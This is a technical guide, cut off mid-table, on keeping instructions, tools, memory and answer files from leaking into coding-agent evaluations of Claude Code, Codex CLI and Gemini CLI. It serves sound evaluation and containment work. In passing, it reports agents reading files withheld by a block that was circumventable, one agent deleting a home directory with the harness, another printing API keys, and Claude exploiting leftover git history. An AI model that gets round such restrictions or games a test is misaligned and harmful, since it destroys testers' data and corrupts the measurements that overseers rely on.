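# Isolating test environments for language-model agent evaluations

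## How hidden instructions, tools and memory distort an agent test

An agent is a language model that works on a task in steps by calling tools. It may run a shell command, read the output, edit a file or search the web. An agent evaluation measures how well the agent does its work, usually as a pass rate, the share of attempts whose result passes an automatic check. Isolating the test environment means making sure that, in every attempt, the agent receives exactly the instructions, tools and memory the tester chose. This takes more care than in a plain question-and-answer test, because the programs that run agents automatically gather a lot of material before the work starts.

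A harness is the program that runs a model in a loop, builds its prompts, executes its tool calls and feeds the results back. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are harnesses for programming work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "an agent" under test as the harness and the model working together, so a pass rate reflects the model, the harness and whatever the harness happened to load.

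A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from start to exit (Anthropic calls this a "trial"). An arm is one of the conditions that a test compares, such as "with the skill file" or "without the skill file". A skill file is a text file of instructions for a recurring kind of work. A tester can credit a difference in results between arms to the skill file only if the arms differ in nothing else. In *AgenticECO* (2026), a paper on agents for integrated-circuit design, the full system has stored experience of earlier repairs but the single-agent baseline does not. The paper therefore compares them as whole systems and claims no separate effect for delegating work among agents.

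### The typed prompt and the received prompt

If a tester types "Fix the failing date parser in this repository," the model receives that sentence inside a much longer text. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the user's input as one part of the instructions that the harness prepares for the model. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), in the excerpt that Briefly reprinted, divides the first prompt into a system message with general rules, a list of tools, and an input section. The tools include those from MCP servers, which are programs that offer an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. The input section contains the user's message, along with details of the local computer and instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which the harness inserts automatically.

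When Claude Code is run from a script, it loads the same context as an interactive session unless the tester switches that discovery off, according to Anthropic's *Run Claude Code programmatically*. This context includes anything set up in the working directory or in `~/.claude`, the configuration directory where the harness keeps a user's settings, instructions, plugins, memory and past sessions. Two testers can therefore use the same prompt on two computers and run different tests, with nothing in either script to show it. Each harness looks for context in its own set of places.

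### Four kinds of leak

A leak is any instruction, tool, memory or file that reaches the agent although the test design says it should not.

Instructions are the most common case, since harnesses exist partly to supply them. The SkillsBench benchmark compares agents' pass rates with and without skill files. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) examines the opening prompts that the benchmark's maintainers extracted from 190 runs in OpenHands, an open-source harness. In 155 of the 184 runs with skills, the prompt listed 48 skills built into OpenHands before the one to seven skills under test. The same 48 appeared in four of the six runs that were supposed to have no skills.

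Leaked tools change what the agent can do. According to Anthropic, a script can accidentally pick up an MCP server named in a project's settings or a hook (a command the harness runs automatically at set moments) in a teammate's configuration directory. If the server offers a documentation search, the agent can look up facts that the tester meant it to work out from the code.

Memory leaks carry information from earlier runs into a new one, through a saved note, a session summary or a file that nobody deleted. In some of its internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the git history, the record of past code changes, left by previous runs. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a September working draft on Claude Code, disclosed that all 138 valid traces in its main study contained extra plugin instructions and a summary of a previous session.

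Answer material is anything that reveals what the grader will accept, such as a reference solution, the grader's code or the expected output. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of memory in coding agents, did not count its first results as positive evidence after a leak. It then tested whether agents in its containers (sealed-off software environments) could still see the reference solutions.

The treatment being tested can also contain answer material, which isolating the environment cannot remove. In one SkillsBench task, the agent computes a distance from earthquake data, and the grader accepts only values within 0.01 km of its own. Zhang and Long found that the skill file names the exact map projection used to produce the reference value, while the task prompt mentions no projection. Agents passed 4.9% of the time without the skill and 77.1% with it. Three tasks of this type made up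 4% of the comparisons, and leaving them out lowers the benchmark's average gain from skills from 18.7 to 16.1 percentage points. Some of the gain on those tasks may come from general guidance that the skills also contain, and Zhang and Long do not claim to separate its effect from that of the answer material. A tester can at least compare the skill file with the grader before the first run.

### What a leak does to the measured effect

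Suppose a tester wants to know whether a project skill file raises a coding agent's pass rate, and plans 60 runs with the file and 60 without it. The true pass rates, which the tester doesn't know, are 60% with the file and 40% without it.

These figures are invented but plausible. In the SkillsBench data that Zhang and Long analysed, the average score was about 30% without skills and 49% with them. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) reports 23% without skills and 40% with useful ones on 30 tasks. The design is ordinary too. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) consists of 3,920 pairs of runs, and each pair has one run with the skill and one without.

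Suppose the tester wrote the skill file months ago and keeps a copy in a personal configuration directory on one of two test machines. Half of the baseline runs take place on that machine, and the harness loads the copy in those runs.

Write p₀ for the pass rate without the file and p₁ for the pass rate with it. Let c be the share of baseline runs that receive the file anyway, and m the share of treated runs that fail to receive it, perhaps because of a mistyped path. Each arm is then a mixture:

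- expected pass rate of the baseline arm = (1 − c) × p₀ + c × p₁
- expected pass rate of the treated arm = (1 − m) × p₁ + m × p₀

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

expected difference = (1 − c − m) × (p₁ − p₀).

With c = 0.5 and m = 0, the baseline arm passes 50% of the time instead of 40%, so the test measures the 20-point effect as 10 points. The measured effect is zero if c + m = 1 and has the wrong sign if c + m is greater than 1.

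Random noise in the difference between two pass rates falls with the square root of the number of runs, so an effect half as large takes about four times as many runs to detect. The last column of the table gives the number of runs per arm needed to match the statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) of 60 clean runs.

| c | m | Baseline arm | Treated arm | Expected difference | Runs per arm for equal power |
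|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 60 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 42% | 60% | 18 points | 75 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 45% | 60% | 15 points | 109 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 245 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 45% | 55% | 10 points | 248 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | none | no number suffices |

Sixty runs per arm is a small sample even without the leak. A two-sided test at the 5% level would then have about a 61% chance of detecting the effect, by the usual normal approximation. The leak cuts that chance to about 20%, so the tester will most likely conclude that a useful file does nothing.

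Medical statisticians have long planned for the same problem, because some control patients get the treatment elsewhere and some patients in the treatment group stop taking it. Penn State's *Adjustment Factors for Sample Size Calculations* divides the planned sample by (1 − R_O − R_I)², where R_O is the share who drop the treatment and R_I is the share of controls who take it up. If R_O is 10% and R_I is 20%, a trial that needed 200 people per group needs 409. *A Generalized Approach to Power Analysis for Local Average Treatment Effects* (2016) applies the rule to a case where only one in five participants complies with the assignment, which raises the required sample from 100 observations to 2,500.

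Adding runs restores statistical power but doesn't correct the estimate. With 245 runs per arm, the tester would only be more confident of a 10-point effect. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* likewise notes that a larger sample alone does not deal with contamination between the arms of a clinical trial. A tester who knows c and m can divide the observed difference by (1 − c − m), which turns 10 points back into 20 but also doubles the margin of error. However, testers seldom measure c. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* found that mental-health trials also report contamination infrequently, and that when they do measure it, the amount is often modest but varies widely.

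For agents, the few available figures also vary widely. Zhang and Long report that the SkillsBench maintainers flagged 58 of 2,333 runs for anomalous skill loading or for skills leaking into the no-skill condition. Even if all 58 were in a baseline arm with half the runs, c would be about 0.05 and the tester's 20 points would show as 19. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) found a much higher rate in *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway*. They withheld a set of example files from agents that build scientific workflows, but the agents read the files anyway in 13 of 48 runs, or 27%.

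That experiment also shows where the formula fails. It relies on the assumptions that a leaked copy works as well as an intended one, that leaks are equally likely in easy and hard runs, and that nothing else differs between the arms. Under those assumptions, the 27% leak should have hidden part of the examples' benefit, and closing it should have made the measured benefit larger, but the measured benefit shrank. In the leaky version, withholding the examples appeared to lower the mean score by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.026). Once Thareja and colleagues enforced the restriction properly, the difference was only +0.009 (p = 0.77). They traced the earlier drop to eight runs with very low scores, seven of which had ended within two turns, before the agent wrote any file. A leak should dilute the measured effect when nothing else goes wrong, but testers cannot assume that a leaky test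 will understate the effect.

### What counts as receiving the file

The shares c and m depend on what it means for a run to "receive" the skill file. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers test tools and skills, separates five levels: exposure (the agent can see that the skill exists), retrieval (a search step ranks it highly), activation (its text enters the prompt), use (the agent follows it) and outcome. Exposure alone can change an agent's behaviour, and harnesses commonly place skill names and one-line descriptions in the opening prompt. A baseline run whose prompt lists the skill is therefore not clean, even if the agent never opens the skill.

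In some treated runs, the agent will see the skill's name and ignore it. These runs still count as treated, though the tester may want to drop them, because the tester wanted to know whether supplying the file helps, and an agent may ignore a file it is given. Only runs in which the set-up failed to offer the file belong in m.

Dropping the runs in which the agent didn't open the skill file can also create an apparent effect where there is none. Zhang's counterexample is roughly that of a useless skill, where every run in both arms passes with probability one half and agents open the file in exactly those runs that are going to pass. A tester who keeps only the treated runs in which the agent opened the file will find a pass rate of 100%, against 50% in an independent baseline arm.

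### Leaks that both arms share

A leak present in every run cancels out of a comparison only if it shifts both arms equally. If it moves the baseline arm's pass rate by a points and the treated arm's by b points, the measured difference is the true effect plus (b − a). Even when a equals b, each pass rate is still off by that amount, so anyone who quotes the 60% as the agent's score, or compares it with another laboratory's figure, repeats the error.

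Often a and b will not be equal. Suppose the tester's personal instruction file, which the harness loads in all 120 runs, advises running the full test suite before finishing, and the skill file helps mainly by giving the same advice. The baseline arm might rise from 40% to 55% while the treated arm, which already had the advice, stays at 60%. The measured effect would fall from 20 points to 5, although no baseline run received the skill file and c is zero. A leak can also push scores towards a limit. In 259 of the 1,421 comparisons that Zhang and Long examined, every run without skills had passed, so the skill could not raise the pass rate.

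Leaked text can affect a score even if it is unrelated to the task. *Signal or Noise?* (2026), a benchmark of skills for web development, included a control condition with an irrelevant skill of the same length as the real one. For some of the four models, the irrelevant skill reproduced most of the loss that the real skill had caused. For the others, length made no difference and the loss came from the real skill's content. The same leak could therefore lower one model's score but not another's, which could distort a ranking of models. Harmful content may also lower scores. In the 30-task experiment in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, the pass rate fell from 23% to 20% with deliberately "toxic" skills, but the published totals do not allow an estimate of the uncertainty, and a gap that small may be due to chance.

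The 48 skills built into OpenHands are a plausible real example of a shared leak. Three models ran both in their makers' own command-line harnesses and in OpenHands, and their average gain from skills was 20.9 points in the makers' harnesses and 15.3 in OpenHands. Zhang and Long conclude that gains measured in different harnesses are not strictly comparable, but they don't attribute the difference to the built-in skills from only three models. That caution seems right, especially since one of the three also had a higher starting score in OpenHands.

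Anthropic points out that runs affected by the same leftover files or the same exhausted memory can fail together, so they are not independent. Sixty such runs provide less information than sixty independent ones, and margins of error that assume independence will be too narrow.

### Valid measurement and security containment

Isolation in this sense is meant to make the measurement valid by giving the agent what the test design specifies. Security containment is meant to stop the agent from doing harm outside the test, and testers need it because agents under test have sometimes reached real systems. A run can achieve one without the other. If a tester copies a personal configuration directory into a locked container with no network, the agent can't harm anyone, but the baseline is worthless. An agent with a clean configuration on an office laptop may produce a valid measurement while having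 access to the owner's passwords.

A clean test environment can still contain instructions, tools and memory. Anthropic advises that the agent in a test should work much like the agent in production, so a tester studying a team's everyday set-up should deliberately load it in both arms of the test.

Both aims rely on many of the same tools, such as containers, separate user accounts, file permissions and network limits. The container in *DreamBench-SWE* hides the benchmark's answer files from the agent, and if the container is unavailable, the program records a failure instead of running the agent unprotected. *DreamBench-SWE* guarantees this isolation only for files, because the run still has network access.

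Thareja and colleagues' experience shows how closely the two can depend on each other. Their harness and the agent's shell ran under the same user account, which let agents get around the block on the example files. The block held once they applied it from an account with higher privileges and verified it before every run. Agents tried to read the files in all 48 runs and never succeeded. The shared account also led to a containment failure. During one series of runs, an agent's process emptied the home directory, deleting the harness and 13 hours of results.

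## What an agent loads before the first prompt

To isolate a run, a tester needs a list of every source the harness loads. For Claude Code, these sources include policies that an organisation's administrators control and text that the harness writes itself. Using `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` to move the configuration directory to another folder removes only some of them.

The table covers Claude Code as Anthropic documented it between June and November 2026. A plugin is an installable package that can contain skills, hooks and MCP servers. A connector is an MCP server attached to a user's claude.ai account. The scratchpad is a temporary folder that the harness gives the agent for each session. The rules change between releases, so a tester should check each row against the installed version.

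| Source | What can leak | Does a new configuration directory remove it? | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation-managed policy | Instructions, tools, hooks | No | A machine or container without the policy files, and an account the policy doesn't follow |
| Signed-in account | Tools from connectors | Not if the tester signs in to the same account again | A sign-in method that doesn't fetch connectors, or the setting that turns them off |
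| User's configuration directory | Instructions, tools, hooks | Yes | Nothing, if the new directory starts empty |
| Instruction files in the working directory and its parents | Instructions, sometimes answer material | No | Clean parent folders, or a switch that excludes the files |
| Project settings and MCP files | Tools, hooks, permissions | No, except for servers saved in the user's `.claude.json` | A switch that leaves out project settings or servers |
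| Plugins, skills and hooks | Instructions, tools | Only those installed for the user | Separate switches for project and built-in items |
| Automatic memory | Notes from earlier runs | Yes, unless a setting stores the notes elsewhere | A new directory for every run, or memory switched off |
| Saved sessions and temporary files | Earlier prompts, tool output, answers | Saved sessions yes, scratchpad no | A new temporary folder or container for every run |
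| Environment variables | Passwords and keys, choice of model, settings | No | A short, fixed list of variables |
| Text the harness adds | Git status, built-in instructions | No | A switch for the git text and a fixed version for the rest |

### Managed policy and the order of settings

An organisation can impose settings and instructions on every copy of Claude Code that its staff use. Administrators can place policy files in a system folder (`/etc/claude-code/` on Linux, `/Library/Application Support/ClaudeCode/` on macOS and `C:\Program Files\ClaudeCode\` on Windows). In June 2026, Anthropic also described delivering policies through macOS device profiles, the Windows registry and its own servers. A policy can restrict MCP servers, add hooks and insert instructions into every session. These policies are not in the configuration directory, so moving that directory does not affect them.

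Policy also outranks anything the tester sets. If several places set the same option, Claude Code uses the value from the highest level. Anthropic gave this order in late October 2026, with the highest level first:

1. managed settings from the organisation
2. settings passed on the command line with `--settings`
3. the user's personal settings for one project, in `.claude/settings.local.json`
4. the project's shared settings, in `.claude/settings.json`
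5. the user's settings for all projects, in `~/.claude/settings.json`

For most settings that hold a list, such as the commands an agent may run without asking, Claude Code instead combines the entries from all levels, so a tester can't cancel a user's list by passing an empty one. Mistakes in a settings file are also easy to miss in a scripted run, which shows no error dialog. Claude Code skips a broken user, project or local file, so a stray comma can undo the tester's isolation settings without stopping the run.

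Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes a few security-sensitive exceptions in which a stricter value from a lower level still applies despite the policy. For example, once any settings file turns off account connectors, no other file can turn them back on.

The policy overrides every option the tester can pass to the harness, so avoiding it means running the harness where the policy doesn't exist. Deleting the files from a company laptop takes administrator rights and would probably break the employer's rules. A container has its own file system, so Claude Code finds no `/etc/claude-code/` folder inside it unless the tester adds one. A separate machine that the organisation doesn't manage works equally well.

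Neither is enough if the policy comes from Anthropic's servers, because such a policy follows the organisation account to any machine where the user signs in. The tester also needs an account that the policy doesn't cover. A policy can also block the use of an API key (a secret code that identifies a paying customer to the model provider), which is a common way of avoiding connectors. In June 2026, Anthropic documented a managed setting that fixes the login method. When it is in force, Claude Code refuses to start with an API key.

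Managed instructions are easier to avoid than managed settings. In September 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* stated that individual settings could not exclude the organisation's CLAUDE.md, the file of standing instructions for Claude Code. By 30 October, Anthropic had added that turning off all CLAUDE.md loading for a session omits the managed file too. Doing so also removes any CLAUDE.md the tester wants the agent to have, and leaves the managed settings in force.

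### Connectors from the signed-in account

Users set up connectors on a website, and Claude Code then offers the connectors' tools in the terminal. Some users have connectors they didn't add, because administrators add them on Team and Enterprise plans and Anthropic supplies a few, such as Claude Docs on accounts where it is available.

In November 2026, Claude Code fetched connectors only if the active sign-in was a claude.ai subscription. It didn't fetch them when a run used an API key, a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, or a token from the command `claude setup-token`, even if someone had earlier logged in with a subscription on the same computer.

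According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, as of September 2026, a scripted run always uses the key in `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` if there is one, while an interactive session uses it only after the user approves it. A script run on a laptop with a subscription login therefore loads connectors unless the variable is set.

Suppose that, in the test of the project skill file, the tester does the 60 treated runs on a laptop under a subscription and the 60 baseline runs on a build server with an API key. The treated agents may be able to search the team's documents and chat messages, and the tester would then attribute any improvement from what they find to the skill file.

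Two runs under the same account can also start with different tools. If a network problem keeps the list of connectors from loading, Claude Code retries up to three times in the background. The connectors appear once a retry succeeds, but a short run may have ended by then. Anthropic notes that only users signed in with a claude.ai account get a scratchpad, so the sign-in method also affects the agent's files. Both arms should therefore use the same sign-in method.

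### How Claude Code finds and joins instruction files

Suppose a tester starts Claude Code in `/home/ana/work/parser`. Under the rules that Anthropic published on 30 October 2026, the harness looks for `CLAUDE.md` and `CLAUDE.local.md` in that folder and in every folder above it. It puts what it finds into the prompt in this order:

1. the organisation's managed `CLAUDE.md`
2. the user's own `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md`
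3. the files in `/`, `/home`, `/home/ana`, `/home/ana/work` and `/home/ana/work/parser`, in that order, with each folder's `CLAUDE.local.md` after its `CLAUDE.md`

No file replaces another. If two files conflict, the model may follow either, so a leaked file can counteract the tester's instructions even though the tester's file comes later. Claude Code loads each file in full up to 4 MiB, so a leaked file is unlikely to be too large to load.

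A fresh copy of the repository for each run is not clean if the copies sit under a folder with its own `CLAUDE.md`. If the project is in the home directory, Claude Code may also load the old `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` after the tester moves the configuration directory. That file is no longer the user's file, but it is still in a `.claude` folder above the project, and Claude Code accepts project instructions from `.claude/CLAUDE.md`. It is unclear from Anthropic's description whether Claude Code would load the old file this way. Keeping test folders outside the home directory avoids this second risk.

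Instruction files can also insert other files. A line such as `@docs/git-instructions.md` inserts the named file, which can insert others, up to four steps deep. Claude Code also loads rule files from `.claude/rules/` in the project and in the configuration directory. If the project's rule files are links to files elsewhere on the computer, it loads them only after someone approves them in an interactive session. A new configuration directory probably has no record of that approval, so an isolated run may lack rules that the team's everyday sessions have.

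Some instruction files load only after the run has begun. Claude Code loads a subfolder's `CLAUDE.md` once the agent reads, writes or edits another file there, even if it only views one file with the shell command `cat`. Rules limited to certain file types likewise load only when the agent works with a matching file. A run can therefore pick up unwanted instructions even if its opening prompt contains none.

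Removing one instruction file can cause another to load. Since version 2.1.277, Claude Code reads `AGENTS.md`, the file that Codex CLI and several other harnesses use, but by default only if there is no `CLAUDE.md` or `CLAUDE.local.md` in the working directory or above it. The user's personal file and the organisation's file don't count for this check. If a tester deletes the project's `CLAUDE.md` to get a baseline without instructions, the agent will load `AGENTS.md` instead if the repository contains one. Adding a `CLAUDE.local.md` for any purpose stops Claude Code from reading `AGENTS.md`.

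Upgrading can make the first run in a series differ from the rest. In some cases, the first session after an upgrade from version 2.1.276 or earlier reads only `CLAUDE.md` files, and `AGENTS.md` loads from the second session on. Before version 2.1.281, some sessions on Amazon Bedrock or with usage reporting turned off also didn't read `AGENTS.md`.

Guides to these rules go out of date quickly. Inventive HQ correctly said in a June 2026 comparison that Claude Code didn't read `AGENTS.md`, and Anthropic still said so on 21 September. In September 2025, Anthropic had said that files higher in the hierarchy took precedence and that `CLAUDE.local.md` was deprecated. By autumn 2026, Claude Code joined the files instead, and `CLAUDE.local.md` was no longer deprecated.

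### Project settings, MCP servers and plugins

Where a run starts within a repository affects which settings it loads. As of late October 2026, Claude Code reads the shared `.claude/settings.json` from the working directory, but on Linux and macOS it usually reads the personal `.claude/settings.local.json` from the root of the git repository. In a git worktree (an extra working copy of the same repository), it uses the personal file from the main copy, according to Anthropic. If a tester gives each of 120 runs its own worktree, all of them can still load the same forgotten personal file from the main copy.

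Claude Code loads MCP servers from several places. Servers that don't duplicate each other all load, but if the same server appears twice, Claude Code uses the definition from the higher-ranked place. In November 2026, Anthropic ranked servers that the user added for one project first, followed by servers in the project's `.mcp.json`, servers that the user added for all projects, servers from plugins, and connectors. Since version 2.1.259, servers that the organisation supplies through a managed setting rank above all of these.

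An interactive session prompts for approval before using the servers in `.mcp.json`. A scripted run can't show that prompt, so it loads the servers without approval. Seeing the prompt in a trial session therefore doesn't mean that scripted runs will exclude the servers. Scripted sessions also run hooks from the project's settings files without requiring anyone to trust the folder first.

A server can affect the run even if it fails to connect. When tool search is enabled, which lets the agent look up tools as it needs them, Claude Code tells the model which servers failed to connect and gives the error. The baseline prompt may then contain the name of a documentation server whose tools the agent can't use. Claude Code also doesn't retry a plugin's server at the start of a session if the server runs as a local program and failed to connect less than 15 minutes earlier, so runs in quick succession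 may have different tools from runs spaced further apart.

Moving the configuration directory removes plugins and skills that the user installed, but not skills in the project's `.claude/skills/` folder, plugins enabled by the project's shared settings, or skills built into Claude Code. Built-in skills can leak into an evaluation, as did the 48 skills that Zhang and Long found in the OpenHands prompts.

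Extra skills may also crowd out the one under test. In June 2026, Claude Code showed the model a list of available skills on every turn, with up to 1,536 characters of description for each, and Anthropic documented a limit on the list's total size. If a tester has dozens of personal skills, they could take up much of that space and leave less room for the project skill's description. The treated arm would then receive a weaker treatment than it would if a colleague with few skills ran the test.

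### Automatic memory and earlier sessions

Automatic memory is a set of notes that Claude writes for later sessions. It is on by default and, according to Inventive HQ, has been since version 2.1.59. Anthropic lists four kinds of notes: the user's role and preferences, corrections and approaches the user has confirmed, ongoing work and decisions, and places to find information outside the project. Claude is supposed to leave out anything it can work out from the code, including debugging fixes, so the notes are more likely to carry working habits than finished solutions from one run to another.

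At the start of each session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of an index file called `MEMORY.md`, whichever comes first. The index has one line per note. The notes are in separate files that Claude Code does not load at the start, but the agent can open them at any time, so the limits don't restrict what it can read later.

Each git repository has one memory folder, which all its subfolders and worktrees share. In the example of the 120 worktrees, a treated run might save a note that the project's maintainers want the full test suite run before any work is finished. If the skill file gives that advice, every later baseline run starts with part of the treatment. The number of affected baseline runs depends on the order of the runs, and it can only grow, because Claude Code doesn't delete memory when it routinely deletes old session files.

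A new configuration directory starts with empty memory, but if all 120 runs use the same new directory, they share whatever the first runs write there. The `autoMemoryDirectory` setting can also place memory outside the configuration directory, and a project's settings file can contain this setting. Subagents, which do parts of the main agent's work, can keep separate memories, and Anthropic lists a folder for these in the configuration directory too.

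Claude Code doesn't load old conversations into a new session by default, but it keeps them in its configuration directory as unencrypted text for 30 days unless the user changes the period. These transcripts include the contents of files the agent read and the output of commands it ran. If an earlier run solved the same task, an agent that can read the directory could find a complete solution there.

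Moving the configuration directory also moves the old transcripts, but an agent that can read the user's whole home directory can still open them. The scratchpads stay where they were because they are in the system's temporary folder, for example `/tmp/claude-<uid>/` on Linux. The command that deletes a project's saved data doesn't delete the scratchpads, so an agent's helper scripts and half-finished answers can remain after a clean-up that appears complete.

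### Environment variables and text from the harness

Claude Code inherits environment variables from the shell that starts it, and a settings file can add others. According to Anthropic, as of September 2026, the value in the settings file generally applies if both set the same variable. A value that a colleague committed to the repository months ago can therefore override one that the tester exports in the run script.

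Environment variables can select the model, the sign-in method and the server that receives the harness's requests. Changing the server can also change what the model sees. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP* listed a custom `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` among the configurations without tool search. Setting this variable to send requests through a recording proxy, which stores each request, may therefore change how the agent learns about its tools. If one arm of the comparison uses such a proxy, the other should too.

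The commands that an agent runs can usually read these variables too. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested four coding agents and mistakenly left API keys from four companies in every agent's environment. One agent printed all four keys when it listed its environment variables. No run used another company's key, but in a different test such a key could give an agent access to a second model or a paid search service.

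The harness also adds its own text to the prompt. In June 2026, Anthropic documented that Claude Code by default adds instructions for commits and pull requests (proposed code changes) to the system prompt, along with a snapshot of the git status. That snapshot can reveal the treatment to the baseline agent. If the skill file is part of the repository and the tester makes the baseline by deleting it without committing the change, git reports the file as deleted. The baseline agent then sees the file's name and can restore its contents with one command. The tester should make the baseline from a repository whose history never contained the file.

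Most of the remaining text is outside the tester's control, since Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's system prompt. Running every attempt on the same version keeps most of it constant, but in June 2026 Claude Code updated itself by default, which could happen halfway through a series of runs. Even a fixed version can behave differently for two accounts, because Anthropic introduces some features gradually. One is a cache that lets Claude Code reuse a server's saved list of tools instead of fetching the current one.

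### Codex CLI and Gemini CLI

Codex CLI keeps its user-level files in `~/.codex`, or in another folder if `CODEX_HOME` is set to one. This comes from core-agent-ide's *AGENTS.md Discovery* (2025), which appears to reproduce OpenAI's documentation as of October 2025. In that folder, Codex looks for `AGENTS.override.md` and then `AGENTS.md`, and uses only the first one that isn't empty. As with Claude Code, removing one file can bring another into use. If a tester deletes `AGENTS.override.md`, Codex loads the `AGENTS.md` next to it.

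Within a project, Codex reads at most one instruction file from each folder and joins the files from the root downwards, as Augment Code, a maker of coding tools, described in September 2026. It looks for the same two names first, then any others the user has configured. Changing `CODEX_HOME` doesn't remove these project files. By default, their combined size can't exceed 32 KiB, a limit that Claude Code doesn't have in this form. A long file in a parent folder might therefore use up the space the project's own file needs, and the treated arm would lose instructions the tester meant it to have.

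Gemini CLI, Google's harness, reads `GEMINI.md`. Dhuri installed the same rules file as `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md`, `GEMINI.md` and `QWEN.md` so that every agent in the October 2026 tests would find it. Claude Code still loads the rules only once, because it skips `AGENTS.md` when `CLAUDE.md` is present. Gemini CLI also came with three web tools, which Dhuri turned off in its settings. Before a test with Gemini CLI, a tester needs to check Google's documentation for the installed version to find out whether it joins files from parent folders and where it keeps the user's own `GEMINI.md`.

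The model can depend on the harness's defaults. Dhuri started Codex CLI 0.163.0 without naming a model, so it ran its default, gpt-6.1-sol, instead of the one specified in the study plan. Dhuri did name a model for Gemini CLI 0.65.0, but its records contained two different models in each of 62 steps. Sign-in for Gemini CLI has also changed. Google announced that it would move consumer users to another program, Antigravity CLI, on 18 June 2026. Dhuri ran Gemini CLI with a paid API key, which still worked in October.

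## Building a clean environment for each run

A tester can keep unwanted material out of a run by giving Claude Code an empty configuration directory, starting it with a switch that skips automatic loading, or running it in a new container or virtual machine with its own home directory. None of these is enough alone for a comparison such as the one between 60 runs with the project skill file and 60 runs without it.

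### An empty configuration directory

Dare (2026), in *Running Claude Code in a Clean Environment*, describes the quickest method. Dare wanted to evaluate project skills without interference from personal prompts, skills and settings, and so created an empty folder and pointed Claude Code to it:

```bash
mkdir -p /tmp/claude-clean
CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR=/tmp/claude-clean claude
```

If a folder already exists, `mkdir -p` leaves its contents in place without a warning, so a second run would start with the first run's sessions and memory notes. `mktemp -d` avoids this by creating a new folder with a random name each time.

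A new folder keeps out only the user's own files, so project files, policies and environment variables still enter the test environment. Using a new folder is good enough for a quick look at how a skill behaves, but not for a comparison that other people will rely on.

### The `--bare` switch

With `--bare`, Claude Code doesn't look for hooks, skills, custom commands, subagents, installed plugins, MCP servers, automatic memory or CLAUDE.md files. Anthropic recommends it for scripts that should give the same result on every machine. The agent keeps a shell and the tools for reading and editing files, and the tester adds anything else with explicit options.

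Even with `--bare`, skills still load from a directory that the tester passes with `--add-dir`, according to Anthropic's list of command-line options from November 2026. A tester can use this exception to give the skill file to the treated arm alone. Managed settings are not on the list of things that `--bare` skips, so a tester should assume that an organisation's policy still applies.

`--bare` also limits only what the harness loads automatically. The agent may still read a CLAUDE.md file in the working directory while exploring the project.

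In bare mode, Claude Code ignores subscription logins and the operating system's password store, so the tester has to supply an API key. The tester can put the key in `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` or use `--settings` to pass a file or text whose `apiKeyHelper` setting names a command that produces the key. Cloud providers such as Amazon Bedrock keep their usual sign-in. An API key also keeps account connectors from loading, but the tester pays for every token.

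In May 2026, Anthropic announced that `--bare` would become the default for non-interactive runs in a future release. This had probably not happened by 21 November, when Anthropic's documentation still listed `--bare` as an option to add and the entry for `-p`, which starts a non-interactive run, mentioned no new default. However, the documentation may have been out of date.

A tester who wants bare mode should pass the switch anyway, because the switch does no harm if bare mode is already the default. Making bare mode the default would be more dangerous for a tester who relies on normal loading. If the skill file is in the project's `.claude/skills/` folder, an upgrade could stop Claude Code from loading it in the treated arm. Both arms would then be the same, and the measured effect would fall to zero without any error message.

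The `--safe-mode` switch turns off customisations, including every skill, but keeps the normal sign-in and built-in tools. It can't be used for the treated arm, which needs a skill, and a baseline in safe mode would differ from a normal treated arm in much more than one skill.

Anthropic intends the `--restricted` flag for evaluation programs that run Claude Code on a shared machine. With this flag, Claude Code ignores user and project settings, limits its built-in file tools to the working directories, and removes the tools that run commands unless the tester names them individually. A coding agent usually needs a shell to run tests, but a shell can read files elsewhere on the machine, so restoring it removes much of the protection.

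### A new container or virtual machine

A container starts from an image, a fixed set of files that the tester prepares. The container has its own file system, list of processes and environment variables. The user's home directory, old transcripts and scratchpads are absent unless the tester mounts them, which makes a folder on the host computer visible inside the container. A virtual machine also has its own operating system kernel, so it protects the host better, but it takes longer to start. Either is adequate for a valid measurement.

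Every run needs a new container. In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) compared agents with and without long profession-specific instructions on 60 bioinformatics problems, with three runs per problem in each condition. The cloud provider sometimes reused a container, and only `/workspace` was empty at the start of the next run. Installed packages and the contents of `/tmp` and `/root` carried over.

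Agents installed packages in 90 of the 420 runs, so some later agents may have found their tools already in place. Not having to install them could affect scores, because each run was limited to 35 minutes and 600,000 tokens. Agents hit one of these limits in 88 of 180 runs with the profession-specific instructions and in 61 of 180 without them. The other 60 runs used a third set of instructions.

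The agents with the instructions solved 46.7% of the problems, compared with 56.7% for the others. Kassis does not attribute the gap to the prompts alone. The harness hadn't recorded which container each run used, so nobody could identify the affected runs afterwards.

A container also can't protect a run from the tester's own harness. Dhuri's agents worked under a low-privilege account in a container that could connect only to the model provider and a local test service, but the harness still gave them the four companies' API keys. The keys that one agent printed went to its model provider as part of the transcript, and Dhuri later revoked them.

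In three other runs, the agent listed the container's processes, and in two of these it saw the command line of the script that ran the whole study. Dhuri notes that the process list revealed the names of the test arms, but not which arm the current run belonged to. The tester should start runs from outside the container and keep arm names out of paths, process arguments and variables.

The table shows what can still reach the agent under each method used alone.

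| Source | Empty configuration directory | `--bare` | New container |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's instructions, skills and memory | Only if the agent opens the old files | Only if the agent opens the files | No |
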